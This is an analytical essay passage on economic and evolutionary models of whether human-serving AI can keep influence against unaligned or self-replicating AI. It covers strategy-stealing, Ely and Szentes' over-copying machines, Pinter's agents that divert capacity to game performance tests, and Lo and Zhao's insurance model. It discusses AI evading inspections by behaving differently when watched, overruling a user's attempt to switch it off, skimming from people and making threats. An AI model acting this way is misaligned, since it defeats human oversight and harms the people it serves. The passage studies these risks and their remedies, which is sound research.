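AI safety researchers reached a similar idea by another route. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that people control 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with aims people did not intend, controls the other 1 percent. He asks whether people can expect to keep 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

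People can keep their share of influence if, for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence, a similarly sized group of people with their own AI could use a matching strategy and gain about as much. This is called strategy-stealing, a term from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by doing what the opponent would have done. The influence also has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for. If the AI buys land or builds chip factories, for example, people can do the same and decide later how the land will finally be used.

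Christiano relies on an argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In her games, players choose actions that determine how they divide a fixed total. The games are symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. Suppose there are 100 players and one is an unaligned AI. If the other 99 know how the AI chooses its action, each can choose in the same way, independently of the rest. The AI is then in the same position as everyone else, so every player expects 1 percent of the total. If the AI controls ten players out of 1,000, the others can form 99 teams of ten, and each team can choose its actions the way the AI does.

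A majority can lose part of its share when the players can't split evenly. Suppose five players each hold 20 percent of the total and choose red or blue. The larger group then gives up its holdings, which the smaller group divides equally. Two allies who pick different colours always end up with at least half of the total, up from 40 percent. Two of the other three can also pick different colours, but the fifth player then has to join one group, which makes it the larger one.

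A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor also proved that in some games a majority can take nearly everything. For example, suppose each player names a number up to 1,000 and the total goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, and each outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of matching it. In a more realistic case from Christiano, people prefer to work with others who share their values. A majority can copy that strategy from a minority, but a minority that tries it will have few partners. Human-serving AI agents that start with 5 percent of the wealth therefore can't rely on this argument.

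In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's starting wealth does not affect the final outcome. A trader with a clearly higher index than everyone else ends up with all the wealth, even after starting with 1 percent of it. This happens because traders can only buy and sell at market prices, while Taylor's players can join together against another player.

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for the assumption to fail is that people can't align AI. If people can build very capable AI but can't choose its aims, building it is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share those aims. People who don't build it make worse decisions and lose wealth, as inaccurate traders do.

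### Paying now or paying later

Suppose two AI agents have accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility. One keeps 99 percent of its wealth invested each period, while the other keeps 97 percent invested and spends the extra 2 percentage points on people. The generous agent's wealth relative to its rival's falls by about 2 percent each period (a factor of 0.97/0.99).

The generous agent loses relative wealth at the same rate as a trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and bets against an accurate one. Its relative wealth halves every 34 periods and falls to about an eighth after 100. At that point the coin trader still has some chance of being ahead by luck, but the generous agent has none because it holds the same investments as the other agent.

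Two percent of wealth is a lot to give away each year, however. An agent that earns 10 percent a year on its wealth would be giving away a fifth of its income. If it gave away only 1 percent of its income, its relative wealth would take nearly 700 years to halve.

A generous agent could also keep up by forecasting better. A gift of 2 percent a year costs the same however often the agent trades, while the losses from a wrong belief grow with the number of bets. Suppose the less generous agent bets on a fair coin every day and misjudges the chance of heads by half a percentage point. If it bets as freely as the model assumes, each year it loses about as much to an accurate, generous rival as the rival gives away.

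An agent that spends slowly may also end up giving more. Suppose both agents give people everything they don't keep invested. The one that keeps 99 percent invested gives a third as much as the other at first, but after 54 years it gives more every year.

Christiano considers people who care about many things besides the long-term future. If the unaligned AI devotes all of its 1 percent to gaining influence and people devote a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. He expects this to be a one-time loss. He is right if people set aside a tenth at the start and save it as carefully as the AI does. But if they draw an extra 2 percent a year from everything they own, the loss compounds and the AI catches up with them in about 225 years. Christiano notes that a majority could prevent this by taxing savers. In this example, a 2 percent yearly tax on the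 AI's wealth would be enough.

An agent that reinvests as much as its rivals and pays people later avoids the loss until it starts to pay. Traders in Blume and Easley's model always keep their promises, but a real agent might not. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) takes up a point from the theory of conflict. If one side is growing stronger, the other has little reason to believe that the stronger side will honour the present deal once it could get away with breaking it. An agent that saves for longer can give more, but it also becomes harder to force it to pay.

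Courts might enforce the payment. Mohseni cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that a law everyone accepts matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that AIs and people can both profit from repeated trade. They set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people. A contract with an AI agent helps only while a court can seize the agent's assets or have it shut down.

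Competition makes enforcement more important. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves displace those that keep less, so aligned AI lasts only while misaligned variants reliably suffer some loss. Monitors, developers who retire an agent, and customers who leave it can all impose that loss. If paying people costs an agent 2 percent of its wealth a year and inspectors catch a non-payer one year in ten, the fine has to be nearly a fifth of the agent's wealth to cancel the advantage of not paying. Very large fines can backfire, since inspectors sometimes punish honest agents by mistake. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that beyond some level, penalties favour agents that only appear to comply or that escape human control.

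If people owned the wealth and an agent only managed it, they would not have to rely on the agent's promise. In a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values directing it and from the things those values favour. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the parent's values direct the guard's labour. Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete human labour at almost everything in the long run, but human values could still direct the AI's work.

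Directing labour takes money, though. An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness because sellers have to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to buyers in proportion to their resources. An AI that wants staples and another that wants paperclips could trade with each other and build factories without doing anything for people who can't pay.

### Following a user's wishes

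An agent that takes instructions may fall behind one that doesn't. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, objected that an AI that respects its user's present wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. He gave the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI, who may know that the opponent is taking better positions but can do nothing except hand every move to an AI that plays only to win.

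Christiano answered that he has broader instructions in mind. Users would tell their AI to make money and then make sure they kept control of any company it started and its profits, rather than tell it to start a car company because they had heard those were profitable. The AI could then search for strategies the same way an unaligned AI would.

Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An AI that sticks to narrow wishes is easier to keep safe but less able to compete than one with broad instructions. Wei Dai thought Christiano was relying on the narrow meaning to argue for safety and the broad one to argue for competitiveness.

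Christiano then explained that he meant what users would want after thinking it over. Serving those wants makes the AI more competitive, but it also lets the AI overrule what a user says now. For example, a user might try to switch the AI off while the AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that we may want to guarantee human control in such cases even if users wouldn't choose it on reflection.

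So Wei Dai is right that keeping control of an agent puts its owner at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how the owner uses that control. Someone who reviews the agent's strategy once a year and can always switch it off gives up little, while someone who approves every trade will lose to rivals that trade in milliseconds.

### Agents that want only to expand

Carlsmith argues that some good values could be at a disadvantage even if AI systems followed them perfectly. His main example is a rival with "locust-like" values that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose several groups are settling space, and burning a galaxy's resources would get a group to the next galaxy 1 percent faster. People who want to live in the first galaxy won't burn it, and neither will an AI that wants to turn it into paperclips. A locust-like agent will burn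 it, so it wins every close race if the first to arrive at the next galaxy keeps it.

Part of this advantage comes from ordinary patience. If one agent reinvests everything and another reinvests 99 percent, the second agent's wealth relative to the first halves every 69 periods. A patient rival could match that by spending less, but it couldn't match the burning without destroying what it was saving for.

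It is easier to stop an arms race than to stop a locust-like agent from burning resources. If two rivals each spend 30 percent of their output on weapons, neither gains on the other and both are poorer, so both have a reason to agree on a limit. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help agents reach such agreements. A locust-like agent has no reason to agree to burn fewer resources, because it wants to burn them.

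Less extreme rivals could also have an advantage, because an agent with good values may refuse to lie or steal, or may stop to ask whether its strategy causes suffering. Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose whichever rival does best against good values. A real rival might have scruples too, or its own dependants to protect. The ranking of competitors may also depend on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. His examples show that the strategy-stealing assumption is false for some possible rivals, but not that anyone will build them.

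Speed and ruthlessness would also matter less if resources were easy to defend. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, one reader estimates about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. Places in space are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever gets to some resources first could protect them with a small fraction of what an attacker would need. On this estimate, leaving locust-like agents unchecked would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent on average.

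The same comments give reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. An agent might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The 80 percent is a guess, and Carlsmith distrusts people who are confident about how wars in space would go. Also, defence protects only what an agent already holds, so it doesn't help in a race for unclaimed resources.

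*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) replies more generally that competition can produce kindness as well as destroy it. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, and many human values seem to have evolved because they help people cooperate and punish cheats. Even among plankton, which compete fiercely for sunlight, no single type has taken over. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

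This reply works for agents of roughly equal power that gain from trade, deal with one another repeatedly and remember who cheated. AI agents may not fit that description, because one could become far stronger than the rest, or two could merge instead of trading. The reply also gives AI agents a reason to be kind to useful partners, but not to people who have nothing to offer them.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to keep locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. He also fears that such control could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

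### Passing aims on to successors

An agent that expects to last a long time must also make sure its successors share its aims. Carlsmith points out that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the resources that checking takes. A human-serving agent can copy a rival's investments, but if it also stops checking its successors' values, it may stop serving people.

Suppose a lineage, meaning a group of AI agents copied from one another, upgrades its software every year, and each upgrade passes 2 percent of its wealth to successors with different aims. After 34 upgrades, about half the wealth serves those other aims. If the lineage could prevent this by spending 2 percent of its wealth on checks at each upgrade, its wealth would shrink at the same rate relative to that of a rival that didn't check. An agent that accepts any powerful successor, whatever its aims, avoids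 both losses.

Software can copy its aims exactly, which human parents can't do, but a lineage has to improve to keep up with its rivals, and an exact copy is no better than the original. Checking that each upgrade keeps the same aims may still cost little. If the checks cost only 0.1 percent of wealth per upgrade, the lineage's relative wealth would take nearly 700 upgrades to halve.

The pressure also applies to unaligned AI with fixed aims. An AI that wants only paperclips has to make sure its successors want paperclips too. If that takes a lot of resources, both it and the human-serving agent fall behind agents that care less about what their successors want.

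### Where the theorem doesn't fit AI agents

Blume and Easley's theorem covers a fixed set of traders who never change their aims, respect one another's property, and can bet on every event. AI agents may violate all of these conditions.

Copying changes the set of traders, but the theorem can still apply if an agent pays for its copies' computing power out of its own wealth, because copying is then just another investment. The theorem fails if somebody else pays. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, every new copy started with a fresh 1,000 units, so a type could spread even while each agent of that type lost money. A human-serving type could spread in the same way if buyers or donors kept funding new copies.

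The theorem leaves out theft as a way to gain wealth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that people are too weak to punish. It can trade with them, steal from them or skim, which means taking less so that they don't leave. Trade always earns it the least. Suppose stealing brings in 10 once and 2 in every later period, because people flee, while skimming brings in 8 every period. The AI will skim if its discount factor is above one quarter. A patient AI therefore doesn't drive people away, but it still takes part of what they have. An agent that insists on fair trade earns less than a thief or a skimmer, so in this case its values affect how fast its wealth grows.

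When agents can use force, some can make threats that others can't copy. Christiano imagines that 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 percent can't use the same strategy if they want the world to continue. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that technology for blackmail would help reckless and callous groups most, because a group that values many human lives cannot credibly threaten to end them. Others can also pressure a human-serving agent by threatening the people it serves. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, since they depend on complex infrastructure.

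Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, but still considers it a good enough approximation to act on. One of his reasons for optimism is that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. This is a good reason while people control most resources and can see what the minority is planning, but it does not help a small group of human-serving agents among stronger rivals.

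When markets are missing, an agent's tastes can matter even if nobody steals or makes threats. The optimist who drove out an accurate trader by saving more needed the right attitude to risk to do so. The economist Tarek Coury and a co-author proved that in incomplete markets a range of beliefs survives whatever the traders' discount factors, and that some of those beliefs never come to match the truth. Many risks that matter to an AI agent have no market. For instance, it can't buy insurance against next year's version of its software abandoning its aims, so it has to hold reserves or upgrade more slowly.

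An AI agent's aims can also change during its life. Its owner can edit its instructions in an afternoon. Christiano points out that an AI that does whatever a particular person wants will change course if somebody persuades that person to want something else, so a rival can redirect it without touching the software. An agent that has saved for a century to help people could then spend the money on another goal. It would have survived by the theorem's definition, but the people it was saving for would get nothing.

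## Can prices stop AI systems that favour their own spread?

An owner who can edit an agent's instructions can correct them if they notice a problem. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy where nobody can rewrite the software that runs production. People can only choose which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices will lead people to withhold electricity from machines that put too much of their output into making more of themselves.

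Economists have a reason to expect prices to stop AI systems that favour their own spread. Under the first welfare theorem, prices in a competitive market lead even selfish firms and consumers to an efficient outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem assumes that firms pay the full cost of what they use and receive the full value of what they make. Under those conditions, an AI system that wastes output on unwanted copies of itself should cost its owner money, just as prejudice costs employers money in Becker's theory of discrimination.

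### Machines that make machines

In the model, machines and electricity are the only inputs, and the supply of electricity is fixed. A unit of output can become either a new machine or something for people to consume. Machines last one period, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

Ely and Szentes represent a machine's software as a single number, h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, software included, and then turns any remaining output into consumption goods. They have in mind both robots that build robots and AI systems that help train other AI systems.

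Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units of it produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. People get the most output when there are 100 machines with one unit of electricity each. Each machine then produces 2 units of output, one to replace itself and one for people. With more machines, each gets less electricity, and more of the total output has to go into replacements. At 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity, produces 1 unit of output and has nothing left for people after replacing itself.

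People are therefore best served by machines with h = 1. A machine with a higher h reinvests more and gives people less, like an AI agent with a higher saving rate. Unlike those agents, these machines belong to people, who can refuse to run them.

### When buyers know what every machine will do

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.1, and buyers can tell exactly which ones they are. Each one uses one unit of electricity to make 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of consumption goods. The electricity costs as much as 1 unit of consumption goods. If the copies are worthless, the owner would lose the equivalent of 0.1 units of consumption goods by switching the machine on, so the owner leaves it off and it makes no copies.

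Ely and Szentes proved that low prices can make the efficient outcome stable in this way, so a few machines of another type cannot spread. But transparency does not guarantee those prices. If machines with h = 1.1 sell for as much as the others, an owner breaks even by running one, because the extra copies make up for the consumption goods it doesn't produce. Over-copying machines then spread even though everyone knows their type.

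Prices can prevent this only if buyers pay almost nothing for machines that over-copy even slightly. If an efficient machine sells for 1, an owner who already has a machine with h = 1.1 will leave it off only if its copies sell for less than about 0.09. For a machine with h = 1.01, the threshold is about 0.01.

### When all machines look alike

At the other extreme, buyers can't tell machines apart, so all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. A machine with h = 1.1 then leaves 1.1 descendants in each generation, while an efficient machine leaves one. If one machine in a million starts with h = 1.1, this type becomes as common as the efficient one after about 145 generations.

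Ely and Szentes proved that the only stable outcome in this case is that people consume nothing. In the example, this outcome has 300 machines, each with just enough electricity to make one copy, so a machine programmed to make more copies cannot multiply faster than the rest. Efficient machines would not help people either, because they would also run out of electricity before making any consumption goods.

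Nobody can escape this outcome by acting alone. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero, and the machines in use put all their output into making copies of themselves. An owner who gave one of these machines extra electricity would just get additional copies, which are also worth nothing.

A small error can lead to a total loss because the number of machines compounds. If each machine made an average of 1.01 copies and owners kept running all of them, 100 machines would become nearly 300 in about 110 generations.

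Owners could instead throw the surplus away. If they scrapped the extra 1 percent in every generation, people would lose only about 1 percent of their consumption. Ely and Szentes write in a footnote that free disposal makes the analysis more cumbersome but leaves it qualitatively the same. They are right about the direction, because machines with h = 1.02 would then outgrow those with h = 1.01, and so on. But consumption would decline gradually. In the example, h would have to rise to about 2 before people lost two thirds of their consumption, and they would have plenty of time to notice.

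### A noisy count of copies

Ely and Szentes think a third case is the most realistic. Before buying a machine, people see a reading of how many copies its parent made, with a random error of at most *a* in either direction. If *a* is 0.1, the reading for an efficient parent, which makes exactly one copy, is between 0.9 and 1.1.

Suppose everyone believes that all machines are efficient. Measurement error then fully explains a reading of 1.09, so it is no more worrying than a reading of 1. All machines with readings between 0.9 and 1.1 therefore sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. An over-copying machine can be detected only if its reading is above 1.1.

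A machine that makes h copies gives a reading of 1 + a or less if the error is no larger than 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is no larger than x. The machine's copies then look ordinary with probability G(1 + a − h). At worst, buyers destroy all the copies whenever the reading is too high. Even so, the machine leaves on average

h × G(1 + a − h)

copies that go on to receive the usual amount of electricity. Efficient machines leave one each, so if this expression is above 1 for any h, machines of that type spread.

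At h = 1, the expression equals exactly 1. What matters is whether it rises or falls as h increases from there. Its slope at that point is

1 − g(a)

where g(a) is the probability density of the error at its upper limit, a measure of how common errors close to the largest possible one are. The 1 is the gain from making more copies, and g(a) is the loss from a higher chance of detection. If errors become steadily rarer towards the limit and die out there, g(a) is zero. The slope is then positive, and some machine with h slightly above 1 spreads. This argument works for any a, however small.

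To see the size of the effect, suppose that a is 0.1 and the errors are triangular: small ones are the most common, and the density falls in a straight line to zero at 0.1 in either direction. If a machine makes a fraction d too many copies, so that h = 1 + d, its reading exceeds 1.1 with probability

d² / (2a²) = 50d²

The next table compares triangular errors with uniform ones, where every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely. The growth figures show how much a type's numbers change each generation if buyers destroy every suspicious batch.

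| Extra copies | Chance of detection, triangular errors | Growth, triangular errors | Chance of detection, uniform errors | Growth, uniform errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent | +0.4 percent | 2.5 percent | −2 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | +0.5 percent | 5 percent | −4 percent |
| 2 percent | 2 percent | −0.04 percent | 10 percent | −8 percent |
| 5 percent | 12.5 percent | −8 percent | 25 percent | −21 percent |

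If errors follow a triangular distribution, doubling the number of extra copies doubles the benefit but quadruples the risk of detection, so only small deviations are worthwhile. A type does best by making about 1 percent too many copies. It then gains at least 0.5 percent per generation on efficient machines and doubles its numbers relative to them in about 140 generations.

The outcome where people consume nothing remains stable because each machine has enough electricity for only one copy. All of them therefore give ordinary readings, and none grows faster than the others. Ely and Szentes conclude that this is the only stable outcome unless AI is perfectly transparent. Ely presented the same conclusion in Oxford in June 2025, according to the abstract in the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025).

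### Errors that stop suddenly

The columns for uniform errors show how much the proof depends on the shape of the error distribution. Uniform errors are as common near the limit as anywhere else, so g(a) is 1/(2a) instead of zero. If a is below one half, g(a) is above 1 and the slope is negative. The expression is then below 1 for every h above 1, so it no longer proves that any machine can invade.

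This doesn't prove that the efficient outcome is safe, because the expression is only a lower limit on growth. With uniform errors, over-copying machines die out if buyers destroy every suspicious batch. If buyers plug those batches in as usual, over-copying machines spread as they do when all machines look alike.

Ely and Szentes rule out uniform errors by assuming that the density is continuous, including at its edges. This is reasonable for most measurements, because errors usually have more than one source. Adding two independent uniform errors of up to 0.05 each produces the triangular pattern in the table.

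A more doubtful assumption is that buyers are certain all machines are efficient until a reading proves otherwise. If errors in the readings follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, no reading can ever prove it. Buyers in the model then pay full price for a machine however many copies its parent seems to have made. Real buyers would become suspicious if the apparent number of copies were high enough.

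Suspicious buyers could protect the efficient outcome in the triangular example by destroying every batch with a reading above 1.09 instead of 1.1. They would lose only about 0.5 percent of the copies that efficient machines make, and no over-copying type would then grow faster than the efficient one. The measurements therefore contain enough information to stop over-copying types from spreading, but prices don't reflect it because a buyer who is sure that every machine is efficient has no reason to pay less for one with a reading of 1.095. A regulator could impose the stricter limit, or an industry could agree on it.

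### Records, audits and master copies

Buyers in the model also see only one reading for each machine. Because copying is exact, all the descendants of a faulty machine have the same h, so averaging readings across relatives could reveal a fault that a single reading would not. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, one reading is typically off by about 0.04, which is enough to conceal an extra 1 percent. The average of 1,000 readings is typically off by only 0.0013, so anyone who kept track of ancestry would almost certainly detect a family of 1,000 machines that each made 1 percent too many copies.

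Inspectors could find a faulty machine without understanding its software, by checking whether its code is identical to the original. In the triangular example, over-copying machines gain at most 0.5 percent per generation, so inspecting about one machine in 200 each generation and destroying the faulty ones would roughly cancel their advantage.

Inspectors could check far fewer machines if they recalled and destroyed every machine with the same code as soon as they found a faulty one. Suppose they check one machine in 10,000 each generation. A family of machines that share code and grow in number by 0.5 percent per generation takes nearly 800 generations to go from one machine to 50. By then, inspectors will on average have examined one of its members.

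Firms could also stop machines from passing on their own software. A company that buys a new computer usually decides what to install on it, and can install a trusted master copy. If every machine in the model started from a master copy, a faulty machine might waste one generation's output, but it would not pass on its fault. The model's result requires faults to be inherited, which follows from its assumption that machines copy themselves exactly.

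These remedies would be harder to apply to real AI systems, which developers constantly retrain and customise. Two copies of an agent may differ for good reasons, so a difference in code proves little. Inspectors also have no trustworthy master copy if each AI system helps to design its successor and the original is out of date within months.

The machines in the model are also unusually easy to catch because they behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A real AI system might make the right number of copies during an inspection and more afterwards. Ely and Szentes point out that more complex behaviour would only give machines more ways to invade the efficient outcome.

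### How long is a generation?

The theorem holds however precise the readings are, but more precise readings greatly slow the invasion. If errors are triangular and buyers destroy suspicious batches, an over-copying type can grow by at most about a²/2 per generation. Readings ten times as precise therefore make the invasion a hundred times slower.

| Largest error in the reading | Generations to double | If a generation lasts a day | If a generation lasts a year |
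| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 140 | 5 months | 140 years |
| 0.01 | 14,000 | 38 years | 14,000 years |

A type that starts as one machine in a million has to double about 20 times before it makes up half the population. In a market that destroys every suspicious batch, with errors of up to 0.1, this takes about 2,800 generations, or nearly eight years at one generation a day. If buyers ignore high readings, machines that make far more copies can also spread, and they do so much faster.

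Ely and Szentes do not specify how long a generation lasts. Software can copy itself in seconds, but in their model each copy needs a new machine, so the pace depends on how fast the economy can build hardware. Software could spread faster by taking over existing computers, either because owners install it when it seems useful or because it breaks in. The model includes neither route, since machines spread only by making new machines and people decide which ones get electricity.

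### Agents that respond to prices

In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to an early draft. The first was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling the machines and the electricity doubles output. If costs rose with scale instead, it would be harder for machines to keep reproducing, which would limit their number, but the fixed supply of electricity already does that. Rising costs would not stop one type from displacing another unless the over-copying type faced higher costs than its rivals.

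Cowen also noted that people in the model can do little except destroy a mutant machine if they detect it. He thought a better contract should be available, one that rewards a machine for doing what its owner wants. But such a contract could work only on an agent that changes its behaviour in response to rewards, and the machines in the model follow a fixed rule.

His last suggestion was to consider machines that multiply by displacing other machines instead of harming people. For example, a new type might make exactly as many copies as buyers order, but take those orders away from older types. People could then lose nothing, even though the older types die out.

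In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies agents that do respond to prices. Each AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without producing the software its owner wanted. The agent's objective gives weight to both the firm's expected profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't directly control how the agent uses the capacity.

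Prices restrain these agents through wages. If many agents neglect useful work, firms have less use for human workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, so each agent has more reason to do it. With the values in Pinter's numerical exercise, this effect is modest. If all agents divert 10 percent of their capacity from useful work, the profit from doing a little more of it rises by about 10 percent. About 8 percentage points of that rise would occur even if wages stayed the same.

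This restraint weakens if diversion makes a disaster that hits all firms more likely. A higher risk of disaster lowers an agent's expected future profit but not its test score, so the agent diverts more, which raises the risk further. The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

To get a sense of scale, Pinter asked several leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 percent chance of a common disaster. We can learn little about real agents from these figures, because the low diversion comes almost entirely from the AI models' assumptions. Some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios imply a much higher chance of disaster, above 80 percent in one case.

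In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for checks that make diversion less attractive. If all firms check more, useful work increases and wages rise. This makes useful work less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving some money from new AI capacity to checks can still leave people better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

Pinter, citing a December 2025 version of Ely and Szentes' paper, notes that selection acts on the agents' objective in their model, whereas the objective is fixed in his. His result therefore shows that prices can restrain an agent that gives some weight to profit, but not that such agents would outlast agents that ignore profit. In two other models, selection does act on the agents, but the models differ from his in who restrains them. Chassang removes human control and has agents refuse to trade with those that give people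 nothing. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people choose which AI systems to restore after a breakdown.

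## Can dependence on people, or on one another, make serving people pay?

In three models from 2026, AI systems can gain from serving people. The reward comes from people who repair AI systems after a failure, people who decide which copies to keep, or other AI agents that refuse to trade with selfish ones.

### Service as insurance

Copies of the same AI system share weights, software and data centres, so they can all fail at once. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT model this risk in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Each generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between a few months and a year. Copies that Lo and Zhao call self-directed reinvest everything they earn in new copies, while the others give up a fraction of their earnings to provide a service to people, such as public-health work.

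In an ordinary generation, service only slows a lineage's growth. But occasionally a failure hits every copy, and any copy that nobody restores disappears. If people restore only the copies that served them, service works like insurance, because a lineage that serves people loses fewer copies in a disaster.

Suppose a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies in an ordinary generation, while a serving copy gives up a tenth of its resources and leaves 1.8 on average. A failure occurs in one generation in 20, and people then restore every serving copy and none of the self-directed ones.

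| Share of copies that serve | Growth factor, ordinary generation | Growth factor, failure | Relative size after 20 generations with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All | 1.8 | 1 | 0.72 |

The lineage that divides its copies equally between serving and self-direction grows fastest. It outgrows the lineage that always serves because it gives up less growth to protect against failure, and it survives the failure that destroys the self-directed lineage.

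Theorem 1 in Lo and Zhao's paper gives the best division in general. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance of a failure in any generation.
- c is the fraction of its resources that a serving copy gives up.
- s is people's accuracy, meaning the chance that they help a copy that served them. They help a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.
- r is 2s − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
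- B is any reward people give in ordinary generations, as a fraction of the copies a self-directed copy would leave.
- a is the lineage's capacity to restore its own copies, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore them.

If people help at random, selection favours no service at all. If rB is at least c, the expected reward covers the cost and selection favours lineages in which every copy serves. Otherwise, the fastest-growing lineage has a share of serving copies equal to

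p × (1 + (1 − s)B) / (c − rB) − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/r − (1 − p) × a/r

or to 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range.

With no rewards in ordinary times, the first term is p/c, which in the example is 0.05/0.10, or one half, as in the table. The second term is the incentive lost when people restore copies that did nothing for them, and the last is the incentive lost when the lineage can restore itself. If people are right 90 percent of the time, the share of serving copies falls from 50 to 38 percent. If the lineage can also restore a fifth as many copies as people can, the share falls to 14 percent.

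In this model, a lineage gains no advantage from being useful to people in general. A healthier and richer population may repair more machines, but those will include machines from competing lineages that didn't help. For serving people to give a lineage an advantage, the benefit has to go to the lineage that provided the service.

### Two ways to lose the incentive

Without ordinary rewards, there is a level of accuracy below which selection favours no service, even if AI cannot repair itself at all. People's accuracy has to be above

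((1 − p)c + p) / ((1 − p)c + 2p)

There is also a limit on self-repair. Even if people never make a mistake, selection favours service only while a is below

p / ((1 − p)c)

In the example, serving people benefits the lineage only if people are right more than 74 percent of the time and the lineage can restore less than 53 percent as many copies as people can. If failures come once in 50 generations instead of once in 20, the limits become 86 percent and 20 percent. Making AI more reliable therefore weakens its incentive to serve, because a lineage that seldom breaks down gains little from insurance against failure.

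These limits also assume that each copy acts independently, so a lineage can have some copies that serve and some that don't. But copies with the same weights and instructions may well all act alike. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours either always serving or never serving. If people are perfectly accurate, the example's limit on self-repair then drops from 53 to 16 percent.

A lineage may also be able to buy its own protection. Suppose people are right 95 percent of the time. A serving copy gives up 0.1 units of resources and can expect 0.9 more restored copies in a failure, so service yields 9 restored copies per unit spent. If backup systems come to offer more than 9 per unit, selection switches abruptly to lineages that buy backups. These lineages still spend about 4.5 percent of their resources on protection, but none of it goes to serving people.

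Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If a fixed number of people do the repairs, each copy gets less help as copies multiply. A lineage that starts with 5 percent of people's capacity to restore a copy would reach the 53 percent limit after growing about elevenfold. This doesn't apply to repairs such as a patch to shared software, which fixes a million copies as easily as a thousand. Lo and Zhao assume this kind of repair in another version of the model.

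Rewarding service in ordinary times is more robust. If people are right 90 percent of the time, a reward of 12.5 percent of a self-directed copy's growth offsets the 10 percent loss from serving. Every copy in the fastest-growing lineage then serves, however well it can repair itself. But people must reward service in every generation for as long as they want it.

### Who does the checking?

To reward the copies that served people, somebody has to find out which ones did. Checking takes time and money, but the service may benefit everyone, including those who never check. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people usually supply too little of it.

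Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check carefully and those who restore copies at random, and assume children inherit their parents' type. In the example, if careful people never make a mistake and AI cannot repair itself, careful people must make about 49 percent of the decisions for any service to survive. If everyone benefits equally from the service, checking leaves careful people with fewer descendants than the others. Careful people eventually disappear, and the service then disappears too.

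People who check for good service and reward it can take over the population if they benefit enough from that service, but only once there are enough of them. When few people check, selection favours agents that don't serve people, so those who check gain nothing from it.

The part about descendants is hard to take literally, because people don't inherit a habit of inspecting software and their institutions change much faster than their genes. But the free-rider problem would arise without inheritance, because a customer who spends an afternoon investigating an AI company uses only their own time, and other customers benefit too. The usual remedies for public goods, such as tax-funded inspectors or testing services that charge a fee, should also work here.

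### When some service is too little

Selection can favour some service to people and still leave them worse and worse off. Lo and Zhao assume that AI copies that serve people help the human population grow, that self-directed copies harm it, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people.

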